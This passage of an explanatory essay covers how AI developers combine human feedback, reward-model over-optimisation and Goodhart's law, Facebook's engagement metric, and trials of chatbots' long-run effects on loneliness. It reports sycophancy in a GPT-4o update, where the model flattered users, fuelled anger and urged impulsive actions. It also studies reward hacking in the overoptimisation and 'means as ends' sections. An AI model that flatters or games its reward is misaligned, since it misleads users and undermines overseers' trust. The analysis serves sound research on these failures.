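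The paper's example is an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons of responses therefore teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. Most users save a little time, but a poorer student may miss the chance to go to college.

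Ignoring how strongly people feel causes problems when an answer matters far more to some people than to others. It is not always bad, though, because a rule that gave full weight to strong feelings could let a small group of extremists control the result. And when disagreement is just random noise of the same kind for every answer, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility.

Under the Borda count, people can also gain by lying about their preferences. If the middle group pretended to prefer Y to Z, Y would beat Z 90% of the time. Y's average would then rise to 0.65 and overtake X's, leaving the middle group better off.

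The result can also change when everyone answers honestly. If the company adds a fourth policy almost identical to Z, X still averages 0.60, but Y now averages (0.40 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.63 and wins. This breaks Arrow's condition about other options. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this matters for language models because they tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The number of versions of an answer in the training data can then affect which answer the system learns to give.

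Many developers reduce each comparison to the answer most people preferred before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, X would stay on top with or without the extra policy. But this rule gives a 51% majority the same weight as a 99% one.

Training on the reward can magnify errors in the rule. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of a higher-scoring answer over a lower-scoring one by a factor that grows exponentially with the score gap times a setting for how hard to optimise. With that setting at 1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.1. At 30, the same gap multiplies them by about 20, so an answer that a large minority preferred can almost disappear.

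### Choosing the rule on purpose

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should treat combining people's feedback as a problem in social choice, the theory of how groups make decisions. People will give conflicting feedback whether they compare answers or write principles, so developers have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the replies. Social choice theorists have spent decades working out which voting rules resist duplicate options or dishonest votes, and AI developers could use those results instead of rediscovering the faults themselves. The argument is convincing but limited. The theory can show a developer what each rule gives up, but somebody still has to decide which loss is acceptable.

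One alternative is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer, so that a wide spread indicates disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues built such models and tested them on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a system into misbehaving. With a model that scored each answer by the bottom of its spread, that rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The disagreement in this data came from different rating instructions. If it came from differences between people, scoring answers by the bottom of the spread would come close to the worst-off rule.

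Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use scores. It looks for a way of answering that raters would prefer to any other at least half the time. For the circular preferences over A, B and C, it would give each answer a third of the time.

*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a range of policies, each balancing the objectives differently, and switching between them according to how a user reacts. The paper presents a framework but no experiments. This approach could reduce conflicts over tone or length, where each user can have what they like. It would not help when a user's preferred answer harms someone else, because the system adapts only to that user's reactions.

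### How companies have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used the online platform Polis to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The organisers favoured principles that both of the main opinion groups supported. Polis measures this by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, so a principle with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 99% in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.59. Like the geometric mean, this penalises an option that one group dislikes, and it keeps the most divisive questions off the final list.

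Anthropic trained a research model on principles chosen by the public and compared it with a model trained on the company's own principles. The two were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. This is unusually direct evidence that public input can change a model, although Anthropic's customers did not use this one. Anthropic and its partner also decided whom to recruit, which statements to remove and how to reword the rest for training.

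OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) takes a different approach, comparing people's preferences with the company's Model Spec, its written specification of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects. Participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. The people agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences because, as OpenAI acknowledged, the model doing the ranking had itself learned from human preferences.

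OpenAI's staff and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a second-hand report, one adopted change clarified that the models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic. OpenAI declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people and postponed allowing erotica for adults, although many participants wanted both. It did not check with the participants that the final wording matched what they meant. The company announced the changes before putting them into the Model Spec, so it had no evidence yet of any effect on ChatGPT's behavior.

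In follow-up work with the same prompts, OpenAI asked people to rate criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10, according to how much they cared. Unlike comparisons, these ratings show how strongly people feel, though two people who care equally may still give different ratings, such as 10 and 6.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans about their hopes, their fears and what they wanted from government. The company reported no resulting change to a model. Claude's current constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, came out in January 2026. Its main author was Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, according to VICE's *Claude's Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026). Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge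 and a Vatican official. One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic openly accepts that the document does not flow "from the governed".

### People who never give feedback

Suppose the assistant writes excellent applications for rented flats. Its 10 million users find homes faster, and their life satisfaction rises by 0.05 points on average. Another 40 million people who do not use it drop down the queue and lose 0.02 points each. Over a year the result is

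0.05 × 10,000,000 − 0.02 × 40,000,000 = −300,000 WELLBYs,

and every rating the company receives comes from the people who gained. More ratings from the same users would not reveal the problem. In Harsanyi's terms, everyone else has a weight of zero.

Non-users also worry more than users about some effects of AI. In Anthropic's survey, 70% of people who never use AI worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. The figures for worry about becoming mentally dependent on AI were 62% and 46%. Experience may reassure people, or less worried people may be more likely to become users, and the survey cannot distinguish these explanations. Either way, a company that consulted only its customers would underestimate how worried the public is. Anthropic did consult only customers in a separate exercise, in which a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 of them across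 159 countries.

Representative surveys can include non-users, but the questions have to cover the right things. In its study, OpenAI asked people which replies they preferred, and noted that this did not necessarily lead them to consider wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. A tenant asked to choose between two letters will pick the one that gets the flat, so somebody has to study the other applicants to find out how the letters affect them. Young children and people not yet born cannot answer a survey, so other people have to estimate their interests and argue for them.

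### Input without power

Critics can fairly object that these exercises make a company's choices look democratic while leaving the company free to ignore the answers. OpenAI kept the final decision, and proposals to change rules near the top of its hierarchy were less likely to succeed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not say who must approve amendments to the constitution. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 43% for independent experts.

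The best argument for keeping a veto is that majorities can want things that hurt other people. Political messages tailored to each reader may please the people who request them and still damage elections, so OpenAI had good grounds to refuse. That justifies someone having a veto, but it doesn't show that the company selling the product should hold it. Consulting people without giving them power over the decision still has some value, because it can reveal disagreements the company had missed. OpenAI also released its data so that others could check how it interpreted those disagreements.

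*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans select three AI constitutions after three months of training. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. The council would choose from documents written by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures, after a government agency had assessed the risks of each.

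This would give ordinary people more power than any of the exercises so far, though people outside the United States could not take part. But if all three constitutions listed admirable values without explaining how to weigh the nurse's ten minutes against the careless reader's overdose, the training method would still determine that trade-off.

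## What happens when a system optimises a stand-in for wellbeing

Whatever rule a company uses to combine people's wellbeing, it has to train its system on something it can count, such as the thumbs up and thumbs down that users give the imagined assistant. Training then pushes the system towards anything that raises the count, whether or not it helps the person asking.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This happens through selection. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 replies to a question about a rash and sends the one the reward model scores highest. A reply can come top because it is good or because its score is too high. Overrated replies may be rare among the drafts, but choosing the top score tends to select them. The error in the winning score tends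 to grow with the number of drafts.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Suppose a reply's score is its true value plus an unrelated random error, and both follow bell curves. If all quantities are measured from their averages, the expected true value of a reply is

score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If values and errors vary equally, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. If the errors have three times the variance, it is half a point better. The result is disappointing but not harmful, because a higher score still means a better reply on average.

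Harder selection makes things worse only if the proxy stops tracking the goal in extreme cases. Warm everyday replies may well be more helpful than cold ones, so a reward model learns to score warmth highly. The warmest possible reply to the man with half a novel tells him he is a genius and should resign tomorrow. If nobody rated a reply like that when the company collected its data, the data contains nothing to correct the high score.

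### When the objective leaves something out

An objective can also omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, people always prefer more of several attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A designer gives a robot an objective that covers only some of these attributes, and the robot raises that objective as far as it can.

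Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community wellbeing. The true value is the sum of their levels. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. The table follows these rules, with a minimum of zero for each attribute and starting levels chosen for easy arithmetic.

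| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community wellbeing | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | **14.14** | 14.14 |

At first the robot gives up a little diversity and wellbeing for a lot of revenue and engagement, so the true value rises. After the middle stage, the losses outweigh the gains and the true value falls. In the last step, the objective rises by 0.14 while diversity and wellbeing each fall by one point. Because the objective rises throughout, anyone who watched it alone would miss the decline.

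Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of possible states at least that good must be closed and bounded.) This tends to hold when each attribute matters less as people get more of it. Second, at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, fully optimising a fixed, incomplete objective by any method eventually reduces value to any given level, however low, or below it.

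The theorem describes what happens when optimisation never stops. It does not show when the decline begins, and a company that stopped optimising at the middle row of the table would have done only good. The model also assumes that people's values are fixed, so it does not cover systems that change what people want.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how rewarding progress towards whatever the objective omits can fail to fix the omission. In its example, an agent earns a large reward for reaching a final goal, then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. An intermediate stage leads to the goal but has no value of its own. Suppose a proxy gives one twentieth of the large reward for every step the agent spends at the intermediate stage. If a full round takes 100 steps, the agent earns far more per step by waiting at the intermediate stage for ever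 than by repeatedly reaching the goal. Similarly, an assistant rewarded whenever lonely users talk about making friends could learn to keep them talking about it.

### Updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a more promising remedy, in which designers check the state of the world at regular intervals and either replace the objective or switch the robot off. Regular checks are not enough by themselves, because a wasteful robot could do great harm between two checks for almost no gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an attribute omitted from its objective only as much as needed to raise a listed one.

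With such a robot, designers can guarantee improvement by listing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and revising the list before the robot has made large changes. In the example, the scarcest attributes matter most, so revenue and engagement quality were the right choice at the start, but the designers should have stopped the robot or changed the list by the middle stage. The robot must also work slowly enough for people to react and not prevent them from changing its objective.

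To do this, designers need to know how much each attribute matters at each check, including attributes they cannot write into the objective. In the table, somebody has to notice that community wellbeing has fallen from 7 to 5, even though the designers left it out of the objective because it was hard to measure. Updates therefore help only if they bring in evidence about what the objective omits. When the company retrains the imagined assistant each month on new thumbs up and thumbs down, it updates the weights but not the objective.

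Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves unchanged every attribute its objective omits. Any gain in its objective would then be a real gain, but the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

### How far optimisation can go before it does harm

Gao and colleagues measured the decline in language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on most of those choices, used these to select better answers or train a language model to produce them, and scored the results with the gold model.

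One of their methods was best-of-n selection, which means drafting n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. They measured how far selection moves a model from its original behaviour by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing among 1,000 drafts gives a *d* of about 2.4 and choosing among 60,000 gives about 3.2. The true reward followed the curve

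*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* sets how fast the reward rises at first and *b* sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the true reward is 0.9 at *d* = 1 and peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5. It falls back to zero at *d* = 10, which means the optimised answers are no better than the original ones, and beyond that they are worse. The smaller reward model's score, meanwhile, keeps rising roughly in proportion to *d*. These values of *a* and *b* only illustrate the shape of the curve. With them, it would take about 200 billion drafts to reach the peak.

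For reinforcement learning, the curve was *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Reinforcement learning moves a model further from its original behaviour for the same gain than the other method does, so the same *d* represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but over-optimised no more than a smaller one. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping optimisation early.

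The best-of-n curve did well in a fair test, because the researchers chose its form using data from up to 1,000 drafts and it then predicted results at 60,000. But the gold model also supplied the training labels, so the experiment measured how a reward model differs from the model it was trained to imitate. With real users, there is also a gap between what people rate highly and what is good for them. More ratings would make a reward model better at predicting ratings, but they would not close that gap.

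*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, with half the error of a simple quadratic, although GPT-4 judged the answers instead of humans. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews work on reducing risk by limiting how hard systems optimise, including papers by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and by Gao and colleagues. In practice, limiting optimisation means stopping near the point where performance on the real goal peaks. A developer can find that point only by measuring the real goal, because the proxy is still rising there.

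### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Likes, comments and reshares on Facebook fell during 2017, and its data scientists never fully worked out why. In January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed would focus more on connecting people and less on "consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*). Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' wellbeing and said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

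Two news reports based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) and Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describe how Facebook turned this aim into a number. Facebook's staff built the first version of the measure, called meaningful social interactions (MSI), in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. To predict how much more people would post, they also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments.

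A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5 points, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30 points. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, or about five words. The company could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. With the multiplier for strangers, a five-word insult would earn 9 points (30 × 0.3), compared with 1 point for a like before any multiplier. The survey had asked about types of interaction, and the document describing it does not mention any questions about the content of posts or comments.

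The change worked by several of Facebook's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts shared by people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Reports differ on whether people spent less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that they did, and Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018) put an early fall at roughly 5%, but Metz quotes an internal note recording an increase in time spent on the feed during 2018.

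Facebook's researchers also found harm. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. In November an internal analysis found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and other large publishers got more clicks when they had more negative comments. In April 2019 two researchers reported complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

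Publishers and parties had learned what Facebook's formula rewarded and were producing more of it. This weakened whatever link there had been between a long comment and a worthwhile conversation. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this an adversarial Goodhart effect, in a classification that Gao and colleagues use. The parties' evidence is weak because they have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own tone. A company spokesman also argued that political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

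Facebook's tests of possible fixes are better evidence. One part of the formula promoted posts likely to draw comments or shares further down a chain of reshares. In tests, reducing its weight for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and the company made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her notes from April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was by then judging a correction to its proxy, MSI, by its effect on MSI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that the robot not stop people from changing its objective. Facebook's engineers could change their system's objective at any time, but management limited how much they could change it.

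The angry reaction had a similar history. It counted for five likes in 2017. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that it counted for four in 2018. Metz reports that Facebook later cut the weight to 1.5, then planned to reduce it to zero in about October 2020. In an internal document, staff asked the communications team whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. After the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, according to a newspaper report that Nieman Lab (2021) covered.

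The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that other reactions had the same high weight, and that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Cato is right that the formula did not single out anger, but a reaction that is rare overall can still be common on the most harmful posts, which would explain why removing the weight from "angry" made a difference.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. It had also begun to ask users about posts directly. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes surveys about which posts people thought were worth their time. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking viewers how well a short video matches their interests, and adding such answers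 to signals such as watch time and likes. The answers give Meta information that clicks do not, but a video can match someone's interests and still be bad for them. One of Meta's stated aims is to get people to return to the app more often.

### Comparing engagement with what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter, now X, from outside the company. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of them. They compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the same person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order. They rated the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to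 see tweets like it.

The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings typically vary. Compared with the chronological tweets, the tweets the ranking chose expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the tweet author's political opponents (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about their own political opponents (−0.17 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD.

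Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18 SD). An average over all tweets would not have shown the political result. Participants had already chosen whom to follow, so those choices cannot fully explain the difference.

Milli and colleagues then tried replacing the proxy. They built each person a feed of the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less criticism of the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So a feed based on what people say they want could leave them more comfortable and less exposed to disagreement. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour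 of less hostile ones, hostility fell substantially and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase.

The audit compared two feeds at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. It also did not establish whether the feelings last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months. However, those experiments could not detect whether the ranking changes what people post, which was the Polish party's complaint.

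### What engagement gets right

Engagement carries some information about real value. The best evidence here is the small overall preference for ranked tweets in the Twitter audit, because the audit asked people what they preferred. Facebook employees who supported ranking relied on stronger but less relevant evidence. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, published a 2018 presentation in which an employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". The employee noted that use drops at once when ranking is turned off, but a drop in use is a drop in engagement, so it cannot show that engagement is good for people. The same employee argued that ranking discouraged personal posts, because it let people collect "friends" they hardly cared about without consequence.

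Engagement data is also more practical to collect than survey answers. Everyone who uses a feed produces it, whereas few people answer surveys, and those who do may describe the person they would like to be. A man may say he wants more foreign news and then happily watch football clips every evening, and his survey answer is not obviously a better guide to what he wants than his viewing history.

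Engagement is a reasonable proxy for separating clearly dull content from content that might be interesting. The omitted-attributes model and the over-optimisation curve are both consistent with this, since in both the real goal can improve at first. Engagement is a poor guide when the system optimises hard for it, when people react to things they would rather not have seen, or when someone other than the user is harmed.

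### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had reason to think the ratings-based reward in its sycophantic GPT-4o update would be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and OpenAI believes the combination weakened the main reward signal.

Changes that look harmless one at a time can together make a system favour flattery over honesty. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.75 and the ratings have the remaining 0.25, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.525. Three changes then each move 0.1 of the weight to the ratings. The honest reply still scores higher after any one or two of them, so engineers who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong. After all three,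 the main signal's weight is 0.45 and the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.675 to 0.635.

OpenAI reported that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In some cases a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

OpenAI's last check before release was a trial with a small number of users, which measured thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These measures were too close to the signal the company had just added to training. A model that learns to earn thumbs up will do well in such a trial, whether it earns them by helping or by flattering. Expert testers instead talked to the model and judged it for themselves, but they mostly worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly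 report sycophancy.

Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm quickly. The full rollback then took about 24 hours. By then, OpenAI was serving 500 million people a week. It acted within days, whereas Facebook took more than two years to make partial corrections. One likely reason is that the flattery was conspicuous. A company would probably be slower to notice a model that was only slightly too agreeable.

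OpenAI said that behavioural faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trial looked good. It was also adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would publish known limitations with each update. Letting testers' judgement block a release matters most, because people can then overrule the proxy. However, OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, and they are not evidence that the new process worked. OpenAI's two posts also report no experiment that removed the thumbs signal alone.

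OpenAI also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, explain why the time scale matters. People can immediately rate the comfort and relief they feel during a conversation, while any loss of skill or weakening of friendships builds up over many conversations. If OpenAI asked the novelist six months later, it might learn that he regretted the praise. It would probably not learn that he had stopped showing drafts to his friends, unless he had noticed this and connected it with the assistant.

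## Measuring long-run effects and turning them into feedback

A user can rate an answer within seconds, but if the assistant weakens a friendship or a skill, the loss may take months to appear. By then the user may have had hundreds of conversations with the assistant, and the company may have retrained it several times. Nobody can tell from one lonely user which version was responsible, or whether the user is lonely because of a new job in another city.

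### Alignment myopia

Denton and colleagues at Google use the term "alignment myopia" for training that focuses on immediate preferences and gives too little weight to later consequences. For example, a student who gets help with an essay saves an evening and feels capable, so she will probably rate the help highly. Her rating doesn't show whether she could write the next essay alone.

They look for conflicts between early benefits and later costs in four areas: thinking, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and control over their own lives. On thinking, they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains gave way to a gradual loss of the expertise they still needed to check the AI's output. On relationships, they worry that people who get used to an endlessly patient chatbot may come to find their friends hard work.

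Evidence of this kind rarely reaches the people who train models. Diary studies and panels, which follow the same people over time, are hard to run at scale. Their results usually arrive after developers have finished the model, and it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular model behaviour. Denton and colleagues want new ways to turn long-run evidence into training objectives, but do not offer one. They also warn against relying on whether users keep coming back, which is how recommender companies mostly measured "long-term value" when they started to optimise for it, because people also keep coming back when they are addicted.

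Their paper is a review and an argument, and it draws on research with mixed findings, including work in which AI companions reduced chronic loneliness among people who already had some friends. Randomised trials are the best way to find out which effects are real, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the trial starts.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can measure a product's effects on its users by taking it away from some of them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, run with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. The participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to go without AI assistants for 14 days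 and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

The control group gave up AI for a day so that both groups did the same kind of exercise. This made people in the 14-day group less likely to report feeling better just because they could guess what the researchers expected.

Few participants used ChatGPT mainly for company, although only about a fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4%, and relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. The trial therefore mostly tested what happens when people lose help with tasks like emails, recipes and shopping.

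Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group. That change would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The 14-day group also met people in person more often (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported (0.10). In daily reports, they recorded more social interactions than the control group, and the gap widened over the fortnight. Their working time, mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly.

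Two weeks after the trial, when everyone was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The 14-day group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither of the latter two differences had been significant on day 14, so a study that ended then would have missed them.

Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of consulting an AI system, which may help explain the fall in loneliness. But only 7.7% of the responses explicitly described turning to people in this way, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. An exploratory statistical analysis suggested that spending more time with people, and finding that time more satisfying, accounted for part of the fall, but the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to socialise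 more. The effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used AI.

If this explanation is right, users' ratings could not have revealed the problem. Suppose a woman asks the assistant for a soup recipe, gets a good one and gives it a thumbs up. Her rating is honest and correct, but neither it nor the transcript shows that she would otherwise have called her mother.

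The loneliness result is fragile, however. Its *p*-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, if the test was two-sided. Zhao and colleagues did not correct for testing both loneliness and mood, because they had registered them in advance as separate hypotheses. A standard correction for two tests would have raised the *p*-value to 0.056, just above the usual threshold. They had also chosen the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the size of the one they found, and small effects that only just reach significance tend to be overestimates.

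Of those who started, 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group. One likely reason is that the bonus for abstaining was $80 for the 14-day group and $5.71 for the others. If the control participants who left were unusually lonely or unusually sociable, the comparison would be biased. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by analysing every survey wave instead of only the first and last. They report that the planned type of analysis, adjusted for dropout, gave similar estimates. Only 81% of the 14-day participants who finished complied fully, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

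Participants also knew which group they were in, and reported their own loneliness and social lives. The evidence that they saw more people is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they felt less lonely, because it comes from both the main surveys and the daily reports, and survived a correction for multiple tests in the main surveys. Together, the results moderately support the idea that ordinary, practical use of AI displaces some human contact. Participants' general wellbeing was about the same without AI, so the results do not show that people are worse off overall with it, and a company that tracked only general wellbeing for two weeks would have recorded no effect.

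### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Most experiments instead assign people to use an AI system. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

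Across all groups, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from holidays or the season. The study's most quoted result is that heavier users were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but it could not adjust for a bad week during the trial.

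A less obvious weakness is that Fang and colleagues held daily use constant when they compared the groups, even though the voice itself affected how long people talked. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day by text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. With daily use held constant, voice was associated with less loneliness and less dependence than text. But holding it constant partly undoes the benefit of random assignment, because someone who talks for six minutes by text may be a different sort of person from someone who talks for six minutes by voice. Personal conversations were associated with a little more loneliness but less dependence, so a single score for a chatbot's effect would hide this conflict.

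Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how the strength of an AI system's relationship-seeking behaviour affects users. People felt more positive during conversations with relationship-seeking AI than with relationship-avoiding AI, by about 2.5 percentage points, but the difference shrank with repeated use. After a month, the estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a large effect in either direction over that period is unlikely. A developer who compared the two systems by users' mood would have chosen the relationship-seeking one, with no measurable benefit to users' emotional health.

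Advice might do more for people than companionship, since they can act on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of the research team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants had a single 20-minute conversation with GPT‑4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or, in the control group, about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% said they had followed the advice.

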